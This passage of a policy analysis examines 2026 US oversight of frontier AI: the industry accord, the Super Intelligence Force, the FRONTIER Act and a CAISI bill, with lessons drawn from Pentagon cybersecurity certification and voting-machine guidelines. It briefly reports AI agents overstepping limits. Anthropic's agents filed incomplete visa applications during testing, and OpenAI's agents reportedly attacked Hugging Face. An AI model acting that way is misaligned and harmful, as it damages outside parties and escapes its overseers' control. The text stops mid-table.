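The accord also leaves the standards to the companies, which promised to meet regularly and write them. This resembles NIST's traditional work of bringing an industry together to agree on standards, but NIST is not involved. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document names no common auditor and no single testing method. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves. The signatories did accept that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

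Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The other named leaders are Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and government personnel director Scott Kupor. None of them comes from the Commerce Department. The force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to review the risks and existing laws and recommend what the government should do.

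At its first meeting in mid-October, the force asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Those subjects overlap heavily with CAISI's. The council can survey expert opinion, but CAISI has the staff and agreements to test models itself.

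The Accord acquired dates on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House statement:

| Date | What the companies accepted |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
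| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The wording on the board committee is the weakest, although the committee is the only layer with authority over a chief executive. The deadlines are also awkward, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to check. Biden's order had the same problem in 2024, when BIS's reporting duty came due six months before NIST's testing guidance.

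### Who would check compliance, and with what power

Under the Accord, each company's auditor and internal team report to its board committee, but no one outside the company has a comparable role. The auditor works for the company it audits, which can presumably replace it, and the reported text does not require anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government. Nothing released by early October, when El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* examined the announcement, gave the force a role in enforcing the pledge.

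Clayton has since claimed one, telling CNBC in mid-October that the force had set out "a protocol and path" for making sure companies carry out the Accord. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* quotes him saying that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat". He gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Clayton said the government immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent a repeat. Such an instruction may well work while a company wants the government's goodwill, but Clayton did not say what would have happened if Anthropic had refused.

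Some of the agencies involved have legal powers. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might pursue a signatory that advertised its audits and never held them. The SEC could act against a listed company, such as Nvidia, that misled its shareholders. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton has pointed to such existing laws, including consumer protection and product liability, as a way to deal with harm from AI. These laws are better suited to false statements and harm already done than to weak controls. For example, a company that honestly reported a poor audit and released its model anyway probably would not have deceived anyone.

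Securities regulation, Clayton's old field, offers a more demanding model. Companies whose shares trade on American exchanges also hire and pay their own auditors, but those auditors follow common standards, and a separate board under the SEC inspects their work and can punish them. AI auditors under the Accord have no common standard and no inspector. CAISI could supply the standard and would be technically able to do some of the inspection, for instance by repeating a sample of an auditor's tests. It would need a legal right to see the auditor's files, and another agency would need the power to act on its findings.

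The task force is also considering mandatory incident reports, which would be the first standing requirement, rather than a pledge, that officials could enforce. Its recommendations are due around the companies' last deadline, probably before the new auditors have finished an audit.

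## Bills in Congress that would give CAISI or a new under secretary legal standing

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill numbered H.R. 9925, would require developers of the largest models to report a serious incident within 72 hours. The Super Intelligence Force is still considering mandatory incident reports. The bill would also require the richest of these developers to hire government-licensed inspectors, and it would let the commerce secretary order a developer to stop using a model. Another House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish CAISI in law as a testing centre with no power over anyone.

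Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026. Both came from a single draft that would have given CAISI more authority than either bill would.

### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It would have made CAISI permanent and authorised $100 million a year for it in fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. That is ten times what Congress gives the centre now.

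According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft would also have given CAISI the new job of certifying independent verification organisations (IVOs). These are private bodies that check how a developer manages its most serious risks. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to hire one. The maximum penalty for a developer that broke the rules was $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

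Certifying inspectors takes technical knowledge, but it is a regulator's job. Companies required to hire an IVO could not have hired one without a certificate, so CAISI could have put an IVO out of business by refusing to certify it. Some developers that let CAISI test their models voluntarily would probably have become more guarded, knowing that the same office supervised their inspectors.

The sponsors then filed the parts of the draft separately, because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). CAISI's part went to the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST. The safety rules went mainly to Energy and Commerce, which writes consumer protection law. The sponsors may have separated the testers from the rule-writers on the merits, but committee jurisdiction also gave them a reason to do so.

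### The AI Security and Innovation Act

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the replacement text drafted for the committee's vote, would keep CAISI inside NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It authorises $20 million a year, double CAISI's present appropriation, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The centre could hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice president's. The whole section would expire after five years.

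The director would test models under voluntary agreements with developers, assess models from foreign adversaries, and help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards. The text gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".

Within 180 days the centre would have to publish a definition of the AI systems that matter for national or economic security, after coordinating with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and CISA. Outsiders could read and criticise this definition, which they can't do with NSA's classified threshold. But the definition would only determine which systems CAISI works on. It would impose no duties on developers and would leave NSA's threshold in place.

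The director would also get a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council, though the council would not have to reply. This would be an improvement, because CAISI had no formal way to bypass the commerce secretary during the Anthropic dispute.

The director would have discretion over publication, subject to NIST's internal reviews. Officials who wanted another halt like the one in June would then be interfering with a choice Congress had given to the director. They could still get the halt by replacing the director, because the commerce secretary would appoint the director and the text includes no fixed term or protection against dismissal.

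The confidentiality provision matters most for the division of labour. It would bar federal, state and local governments from using information that a company gave the centre to regulate the company's related activities, a much stricter separation than today's. If a developer gave CAISI an unreleased model and notes on where its safeguards fail, BIS could not use those notes to justify a restriction, so the developer's engineers could be frank.

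Whether the ban covers CAISI's own test results is less clear. The company did not write them, but CAISI could only obtain them by testing a model that the company supplied. If the ban does cover them, the Commerce Department could learn that a model is dangerous and be unable to use its best evidence. If it doesn't, a developer would still risk a restriction every time it submitted a model. Congress could protect the company's documents while letting CAISI pass on serious findings. Developers would lose some of the protection, but a complete ban seems excessive even if it encourages candour, because the government tests models partly so that it can act on what it finds.

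### The FRONTIER Act's under secretary and thresholds

The FRONTIER Act relies on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and does not mention CAISI or NIST. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary. The bill does not require Senate confirmation, though that is usual for under secretaries, including Kessler at BIS.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, mainly criticises how little the bill does to set up that office. The under secretary's post appears in the bill's list of definitions, and no other section sets up an office or staff. The bill authorises no appropriation, and fees from large developers would cover only the cost of a public register. The secretary could staff the office with CAISI's researchers, which would give it expertise quickly and end CAISI's distance from enforcement. If the secretary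 hired new people instead, the office would compete with CAISI for a small group of specialists.

The under secretary would write binding minimum requirements for developers' safety plans within 180 days, after public comment. Which duties applied to a company would depend on its compute and its finances:

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained or started training a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
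| Large frontier | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire a yearly auditor; register |
| Very large frontier | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire an IVO for continuous assessment |

A company has to meet both financial tests to count as "large", so a laboratory that had raised $3 billion from investors, spent it on training and sold nothing would not need a safety plan or an auditor. Revenue is a poor measure of the danger a company poses, though it is a reasonable measure of whether the company can afford the paperwork.

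The compute threshold is the one from Biden's 2023 order, and here it includes the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that developers do after the first training run. The under secretary would review it at least every two years but could only raise it. The bill requires the review to consider improvements in algorithms, which are mostly a reason to lower it. If better methods halve the compute needed for some ability, a model that would have taken 1.5 × 10^26 operations takes 7.5 × 10^25 and is no longer covered, though it is just as capable. Allowing only increases protects small companies from an ambitious regulator, but it also means that if the government's specialists found a dangerous class of smaller models, they would have to ask Congress for a new law. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) records a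 Senate bill with the same threshold, under which the secretary would have recommended changes to Congress based on models' capabilities.

The bill also doesn't assign anyone to find developers that fail to register. It places no duties on cloud providers, and the under secretary could not inspect a data centre or demand a customer's records. A company that rented chips and kept quiet about a large training run would be breaking the law, but the government would probably find out only through a whistleblower or by chance. BIS's abandoned 2024 proposals would have given the government two sources of information to check.

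### How independent verification would work

An organisation applying to become an IVO would first send the under secretary a plan with its proposed benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications. The under secretary could grant a license only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Judging the plan would be technically demanding, because it requires telling a good test for biological-weapons ability from a bad one. CAISI's researchers do such work now, but the bill provides only for expert panels to advise on licenses.

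Each very large developer would then hire a licensed IVO and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to answer the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to give an opinion on the answer. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer would have to send the under secretary a summary that included the opinion and publish a redacted copy of the report. The rules would also cover models that a developer uses only internally.

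The bill would therefore require the developer, but not the government, to respond. The under secretary would have to review developers' incident reports but not IVO reports.

Supporters argue that private organisations can do this better than an office in Commerce. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that backs the bill, says the bill would use the expertise and greater capacity of competing industry specialists and leave the department to set licensing criteria. The argument is strongest on money and staff, because an IVO could charge a company with billions in revenue what the work costs, while CAISI has to cover every model in the world from its small appropriation. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed the IVO idea, adds that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can amend a law.

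But the developer would choose its own IVO. An IVO that wrote harsh reports might lose its client at the next renewal, and only a handful of companies are rich enough to be clients. However, the bill would require the under secretary to revoke an IVO's license if models it had assessed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. IVOs would therefore also have good reason to put their warnings in writing. Still, losing a client is more common than a catastrophe, so I expect the commercial pressure to be stronger in an ordinary year.

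Lawsuits would do little to discipline an IVO, because it would be immune from almost all claims after a disaster, except those for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. Without that immunity, perhaps few organisations would take the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt any of them.

The standard that IVOs would apply is harder to defend. They would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A tester can estimate how much a model helps someone build a pathogen, but whether that risk is worth taking for better medicines and higher productivity is a political judgement, and the bill gives much of it to a contractor. Two competent IVOs could agree on every test score and still reach different verdicts. The under secretary could reduce this problem by writing detailed minimum requirements for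 assessments, and CAISI could supply a common set of tests, but the bill leaves both to the department's discretion.

Verification would also start slowly. The licensing rules are due 180 days after the bill becomes law, and developers would then have a year from the first license to hire an IVO. Even if the department met its deadline and issued a license the same day, the first report could still be two years away. If the under secretary never licensed anyone, the duty would never start.

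### Fines and emergency orders

The under secretary could not fine anyone. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports, would have to sue. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. Failing to register would cost $10,000 a day.

A developer could incur these fines by hiding an incident, refusing its IVO access or breaking its own safety plan, but not by ignoring an IVO's recommendations. The under secretary could write rules on when corrective action is required, but the bill doesn't clearly set a penalty for breaking them. A developer with a bad report might therefore face no consequence except publicity until the danger became imminent. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early.

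The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident threatens to kill or badly injure over 50 people, or to cause property losses above $1 billion. An IVO that found such a danger would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, with renewals. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

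If this procedure had applied to the June order against Anthropic, Lutnick would have had to describe the danger with reasonable particularity, state what would end the order, and send Congress a copy within three days. Anthropic could have asked for a hearing, where the department would have had to show adequate evidence.

It might not have got its models back sooner. Lutnick's actual order lasted only 18 days, while the secretary could take 30 days to decide after a hearing request, and courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

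The bill is weakest on technical evidence. A provisional order would not require a technical assessment. The secretary would have to prepare one before a final order, but only "if the Secretary has published methods bearing on the finding". This would create a bad incentive, because the secretary could avoid the assessment by not publishing methods. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could ignore the advice, and CAISI would have no formal role.

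The bill partly settles Hoefer's question about whether a model must add to what attackers can already do. Help with a weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", which would have supported Anthropic's argument that other models could find the same software flaws. But a separate exemption for public information covers only information available from a source other than an AI model, so a developer could not be sure that help available from a competitor's model would count as publicly available.

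Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders. The wording leaves room for another is-informed letter, though it looks like a ban on one. BIS could argue that Lutnick's stated reason, possible diversion to foreign military intelligence, is a different ground. Anthropic could have sued and argued that the real ground was the jailbreak, which would at least have been a clearer case than it had in June.

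### Where CAISI should sit

The two bills assign the five tasks of oversight as follows:

| Task | AI Security and Innovation Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | CAISI, for its own work and voluntary standards | The under secretary, through binding rules |
| Measuring | CAISI, with developers' consent or on foreign models | Developers, and IVOs for the very largest |
| Verifying | CAISI checks only whether companies adopt voluntary standards | Auditors and IVOs that developers hire |
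| Deciding | No change | The developer, unless the commerce secretary issues an order |
| Enforcing | No change | The Justice Department and participating state attorneys general |

Congress could pass both bills, since they hardly overlap. Commerce would then have a testing centre whose information it might not be allowed to use for regulation, and a regulator with no testers of its own. One sentence in either bill could connect the two offices, for example by requiring the under secretary to ask CAISI for an assessment and respond to it in writing.

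Keeping CAISI as a measuring body has support from both parties, but its supporters disagree about whether it should focus on standards or evaluation. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants it to stick to standards. A standards body has less reason to quarrel with companies or hold secrets, so it would be easier to protect from politics. The committee's text follows Obernolte's view, making evaluation CAISI's own job and having it assist NIST's other laboratories with standards. Evaluation seems the better priority because NIST already has people who write standards, while few other civilian offices can test a frontier model.

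The June draft gave CAISI regulatory tasks, which would have made its expertise much harder to ignore, because an office that licenses inspectors has to be consulted. But CAISI would also have needed lawyers, investigators and an appeals process, and much of the $100 million a year would have gone to these instead of research. The sponsors later chose a separate under secretary, which avoids this problem but risks creating a regulator that understands less about AI than the companies it regulates.

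The export-control disputes of November gave a new argument to lawmakers who want to take the work out of Commerce because the department also promotes business. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to licensing records, Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers by May, including companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None had shipped by then. The approvals are a reason to separate the people who measure the danger from those who want the sales, though they don't prove bad judgement, since someone in government has to weigh exports against security.

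The Department of Energy is the usual alternative to NIST. Its national laboratories have supercomputers, cleared staff and long experience with weapons secrets. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have Energy evaluate models trained with more than 10^26 operations and would bar developers that did not take part from releasing their models. The programme would compete with CAISI, which would stay at NIST.

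The Department of Energy also has the same conflict. It inherited much of its work from the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two functions in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and the promotional work later moved to Energy. Moving CAISI there would also disrupt its agreements with developers, and it might lose staff who deliberately chose a civilian science agency.

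The Future of AI Innovation Act, a bipartisan Senate bill of 2024, would have established the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, at NIST. The institute would have worked mainly on voluntary standards and cooperated with the national laboratories on places to test models. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill that July, but it never became law. Using the Department of Energy's computers and specialists would bring most of the technical benefits of moving the institute there, without the disruption.

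The committee's text for H.R. 9363 allows but does not require the commerce secretary to study transferring CAISI, and the study would cover only moves within the Commerce Department. The secretary could study putting CAISI under BIS, which is part of the department and enforces export controls, but not moving it to the Energy Department.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act 29–0 on 25 June. The committee put off any change to the centre's funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By mid-September, neither the bill nor the others the committee had approved from the June draft had reached the House floor, and the House appears not to have voted on them since.

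The FRONTIER Act has moved less. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced. Its co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Obernolte said in mid-September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined bill might be ready for a floor vote in December.

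This plan was disrupted when Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Trahan began rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that he had not agreed to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that she had released an outline of it but not the full text.

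The July bill and Trahan's outline seem to differ mainly on state laws. The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's outline would override weaker state laws but keep stricter ones. Technology companies want one national set of rules, so her change would remove much of their reason to support a federal regulator. Supporters of state laws object to the July bill partly because its ban on state duties has no delayed start, while developers would have a year to publish their first safety plans. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress not to override state laws before the federal replacements were ready.

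The annual defence bill is the other possible route, because Congress passes one every year and members attach unrelated measures to it. An attempt to use the fiscal 2026 bill to override state AI laws failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In November 2026 the public argument over the fiscal 2027 bill was about chip exports. Lau and colleagues list four AI-related bills as sources for that bill's language, and all four deal with chip exports rather than CAISI.

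Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again in the new Congress. Democrats will then control the committees, but their 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Trahan will need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. In the Senate, much will depend on Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. She was a sponsor of the 2024 bill and put forward her own AI framework in October.

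## NIST standards enforced by others: defence contractors and voting machines

NIST, the institute that houses CAISI, has long written technical documents that nobody has to follow until another body makes them compulsory. The Pentagon made NIST's cybersecurity requirements compulsory by putting them into its contracts. For voting machines, NIST helps draft guidelines and a small federal agency, the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), adopts them. Most states require new machines to have federal certification.

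Both arrangements have had problems. The Pentagon accepted contractors' own claims of compliance for years, began phasing in a certification programme in November 2025, and suspended the main part of it eight months later. The EAC took more than 15 years to fully rewrite its 2005 guidelines, and since July 2026 it has had no commissioners who could change them.

### From a contract clause to a self-reported score

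NIST Special Publication 800-171, first published in June 2015, describes how a company should protect "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, such as the engineering drawings for a missile part. The version the Pentagon uses has 110 requirements. For example, contractors have to limit who can log in, ask users for a second proof of identity besides a password, and keep records of network activity.

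The Pentagon made the list binding through DFARS 252.204-7012, a standard clause in its purchasing rules. Companies that sign a contract containing the clause promise to implement the NIST requirements, report cyber incidents, preserve images of affected systems and pass the duties on to certain subcontractors, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review*. Contractors had until the end of 2017 to comply. The Pentagon needed no new law because a customer can set conditions for its suppliers, but this method reaches only companies that want Pentagon business.

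At first, a contractor only had to sign the contract to attest that it complied. In July 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently using basic protections such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication. The Pentagon had no process for checking a company's networks against the NIST standard before awarding a contract, so a year and a half after the compliance deadline, officials had little idea which contractors met it.

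From November 2020, the Pentagon made contractors assess themselves and post a score in a government database. A company starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each unmet requirement, depending on how serious the gap is. One that misses eight five-point requirements and six one-point requirements gets:

110 − (8 × 5) − (6 × 1) = 64

A company that meets none of them scores −203. Contracting officers could now compare suppliers, but the suppliers were still marking their own work.

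A false score does carry a legal risk. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly bills it on false grounds, and a whistleblower who brings the case can keep a share. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which had worked on Army, Missile Defense Agency and NASA contracts. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports allegations that the companies lacked required security plans for long periods, did not fully implement NIST's controls, submitted inaccurate assessments and stored protected documents with a cloud provider without ensuring it met the required security standard.

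The government did not have to show that anyone had stolen anything, which makes the Act effective against false reports. But enforcement is slow, and the alleged false claims began in January 2018, almost nine years before the settlement. If a foreign intelligence service can get into a contractor's network during that time, a later fine cannot undo the theft of any drawings.

### The certification programme and its suspension

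The Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check contractors before they won work. The first design had five levels and added some of the Pentagon's own requirements to NIST's 110. In 2021 officials cut it to three levels, expanded self-assessment and dropped the Pentagon's additions at the middle level, leaving only NIST's requirements there.

| Level | What the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses it |
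|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | The 110 in SP 800-171 | An accredited outside firm for most, the contractor itself for a few; every three years |
| 3 | Some of the more sensitive controlled information | The 110 and 24 more from another NIST publication | The Pentagon's own assessment centre, every three years |

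Level 2 was central to the programme. The Pentagon expected about 35 percent of its contractors to need an outside Level 2 assessment and only 2 percent to qualify for a Level 2 self-assessment, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). A contractor that fell somewhat short could pass conditionally and then had 180 days to close the gaps.

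Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and required only self-assessments. Phase 2, which would bring in the outside assessors, was to start on 10 November 2026. Level 3 would have followed in 2027 and full coverage of new contracts in 2028.

There were never enough assessors for this schedule. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cited experts who thought the programme needed thousands of assessors and had around 100. If the Pentagon has 200,000 contractors and 35 percent need an outside assessment every three years, assessors have to complete roughly 23,000 a year. That is about 230 for each of the 100 assessors, or nearly one every working day. The phase-in would have spread out the first assessments, but not nearly enough for 100 assessors to keep up.

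On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, suspended Phase 2 and all later stages. The Department of War's announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), said "prohibitive compliance costs" were driving innovative companies out of defence work. The department kept the self-assessments, promised some government-led checks, and gave a task force 60 days to review the programme. In September a binding instruction required contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from active solicitations and existing contracts.

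The cost complaint is serious, but outside assessors seem to account for only part of the cost. The Pentagon cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. If the two groups of firms are otherwise similar, about two-thirds of the cost remains without the outside assessor. Most of the money presumably pays for security work and paperwork that contractors already had to do under the 2017 deadline.

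The estimates may also be high for very small firms. The head of SmartCert, a company of five people, told a House hearing on 18 November that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessment and any repairs, which is still a lot of money for a firm that size. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that he and other witnesses mostly wanted the Pentagon to mark sensitive information more precisely, because companies now secure whole packages of data when only a small part needs protection. He said the task force had concluded that clearer marking could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

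Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, made a more basic criticism at a conference in September. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said, because an assessment records a company's position at one moment. She also complained that the programme did not address how to make a manufacturing line resilient. Her first point applies even more strongly to a self-assessment, which nobody else has checked. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the review that there was "absolutely no substitute" for third-party verification. It has an interest in saying so, but the inspector general's findings from the years of self-attestation support the claim.

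Nobody seems able to show how much security the money buys. In December 2021, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the Pentagon develop measures of whether the programme was achieving its purpose. Without them, officials in 2026 could estimate the cost of certification but not the thefts it would prevent, which made the programme easy to suspend.

The review included people from the Pentagon's purchasing, intelligence, legal and information offices, the Small Business Administration and the White House, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). Davies did not mention NIST when she described the group, although the certification covered NIST's requirements. The task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).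 The suspension was still in force in mid-November.

Large contractors have kept some pressure on their subcontractors to comply. In a summer survey, only 23.3 percent of prime contractors said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors, and 39.5 percent were undecided, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells assessments, and its respondents may be keener on certification than most contractors. But a prime contractor has its own reasons to care about security at small suppliers, because a leak there can expose its designs too.

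### Why the Pentagon kept a version that NIST had replaced

NIST published Revision 3 of SP 800-171 on 14 May 2024. The Pentagon's contract clause referred to whichever version was in effect when officials invited bids, so new contracts would have required Revision 3 automatically. On 2 May, the Pentagon told its contracting officers to write Revision 2 into the clause instead. The certification rule it issued that October also named Revision 2. In July 2026, more than two years after NIST had replaced Revision 2, the Pentagon said it would keep enforcing that version during the suspension.

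NIST had good technical reasons for the update. It merged overlapping requirements, cutting the total from 110 to 97, and added new groups of requirements, including one on risks from suppliers. Many of the merged requirements have several parts, so the lower total doesn't mean less work.

The Pentagon also had good reasons to wait. It had built a scoring system around the 110 requirements, assessors had trained on them, and contractors had spent years and large sums working to meet them. Without a fixed version, a company with a dozen contracts signed at different times could have had to meet different versions for different offices on the same network. The Justice Department also needs to know exactly what a contractor promised before it can accuse the contractor of lying.

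Federal rule-making adds a legal obstacle. An agency can make an outside publication binding by citing it in a regulation, but it must cite a particular edition, and later revisions aren't binding until the agency amends the regulation. This restriction is sensible, because if the Pentagon automatically enforced whatever NIST published next, NIST's scientists could impose costs on thousands of companies without approval from any official responsible for those costs.

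An enforcing agency therefore tends to freeze the standard when enforcement becomes serious. While compliance mostly meant signing a contract, the Pentagon could use a clause that followed NIST's latest version. Once it planned to send assessors and deny contracts to companies that failed, it needed a fixed list of requirements.

A compute threshold would probably freeze in the same way, and it would age faster. Suppose better training methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, and an enforcing agency leaves its threshold at 10^26 FLOP for two and a half years, about as long as the Pentagon had stayed with Revision 2 by late 2026. The compute needed to build a model that once sat exactly on the threshold falls to:

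10^26 ÷ 2^2.5 ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A developer could then build an equally capable model with less than a fifth of the compute that triggers the rule. The rate of one halving a year is debatable, but a contractor's password policy loses its value much more slowly.

In other respects a threshold is easier to revise. A new edition of SP 800-171 can force a company to rebuild its network, while a new threshold mostly changes which companies have to report or submit to tests. Companies near the threshold will still object, especially if the duties are expensive. An agency could reduce these objections by announcing each change well ahead and applying it only to training runs that start after a set date.

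Congress could also put a formula in the law. Each year, the Federal Trade Commission adjusts the size at which companies must report a merger, using a statutory formula based on national output, so it doesn't have to reopen the argument each time. A formula for AI would be harder because researchers disagree about how fast training methods improve, whereas economists publish an accepted figure for national output. CAISI could measure the rate of improvement, but its measurement would then directly change the legal threshold, and companies would have a strong incentive to lobby over it.

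In Revision 3, NIST also left blanks in some requirements, such as how long an account can go unused before a company must disable it, and let the agency using the standard fill them in. The Pentagon published its choices in April 2025, although it still did not require Revision 3. For compute, CAISI could write the counting method, including the numerical precision that BIS left out of its 2024 proposal, and BIS could set the threshold. BIS could then change the threshold without reopening the method, and CAISI could correct a technical mistake without appearing to change who was covered. They would still have to agree on which changes count as technical, since a different counting method can move a company above or below the threshold.

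### How NIST's voting guidelines reach a polling station

Congress passed the Help America Vote Act in 2002, after unreliable punch-card machines contributed to the disputed presidential count in Florida. Some members wanted a federal agency that could give orders to the states, and others wanted one that would only help them. They settled on the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which has four commissioners, no more than two from the same party, and very little power to make rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC)* (2026) describes the agency's duties as mostly encouraging states to act rather than compelling them.

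NIST's director chairs the 15-member committee that develops the technical guidelines. The committee also includes election officials, people with disabilities and technology experts. The commissioners decide whether to adopt the guidelines. When they do, the Act requires the committee's recommendations to appear in the Federal Register, so readers can see where the commissioners departed from them.

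NIST also evaluates the private laboratories that test the machines and gives the commissioners a list of those it recommends accrediting. The commissioners may accredit a laboratory that isn't on the list, but they have to publish an explanation. This requirement is close to a duty to respond, but it doesn't apply when the commissioners decline to accredit a laboratory that NIST recommended, and it sets no time limit.

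A manufacturer takes its machine to one of these laboratories, and EAC staff follow the testing and decide whether to certify. The guidelines are voluntary under federal law but matter because of state law. VotingWorks, which makes the newest certified machine, could offer its system in only a few states before the EAC approved it in September 2026 and in nearly all states afterwards, its director told Stella (2026), in *Despite Trump’s efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency*. The EAC can also revoke a certification, which could shut a manufacturer out of most of the market.

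### Fifteen years to version 2.0

The EAC adopted its first guidelines in December 2005 and released a modest update for public comment in 2009. The Act requires three votes for any official action, but the commission fell below three members in December 2010 and had none from December 2011.

This was mostly deliberate. Republicans in Congress wanted to abolish the agency, and the House Appropriations Committee recommended cutting or eliminating its funding every year from fiscal 2012 to 2018. For part of that time, the Senate stopped confirming commissioners and some party leaders stopped suggesting candidates. Leaving the seats empty was enough to stop the agency from making policy, so its opponents didn't need to win a vote to repeal the Help America Vote Act.

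| Period without three commissioners | Length | Effect on the guidelines |
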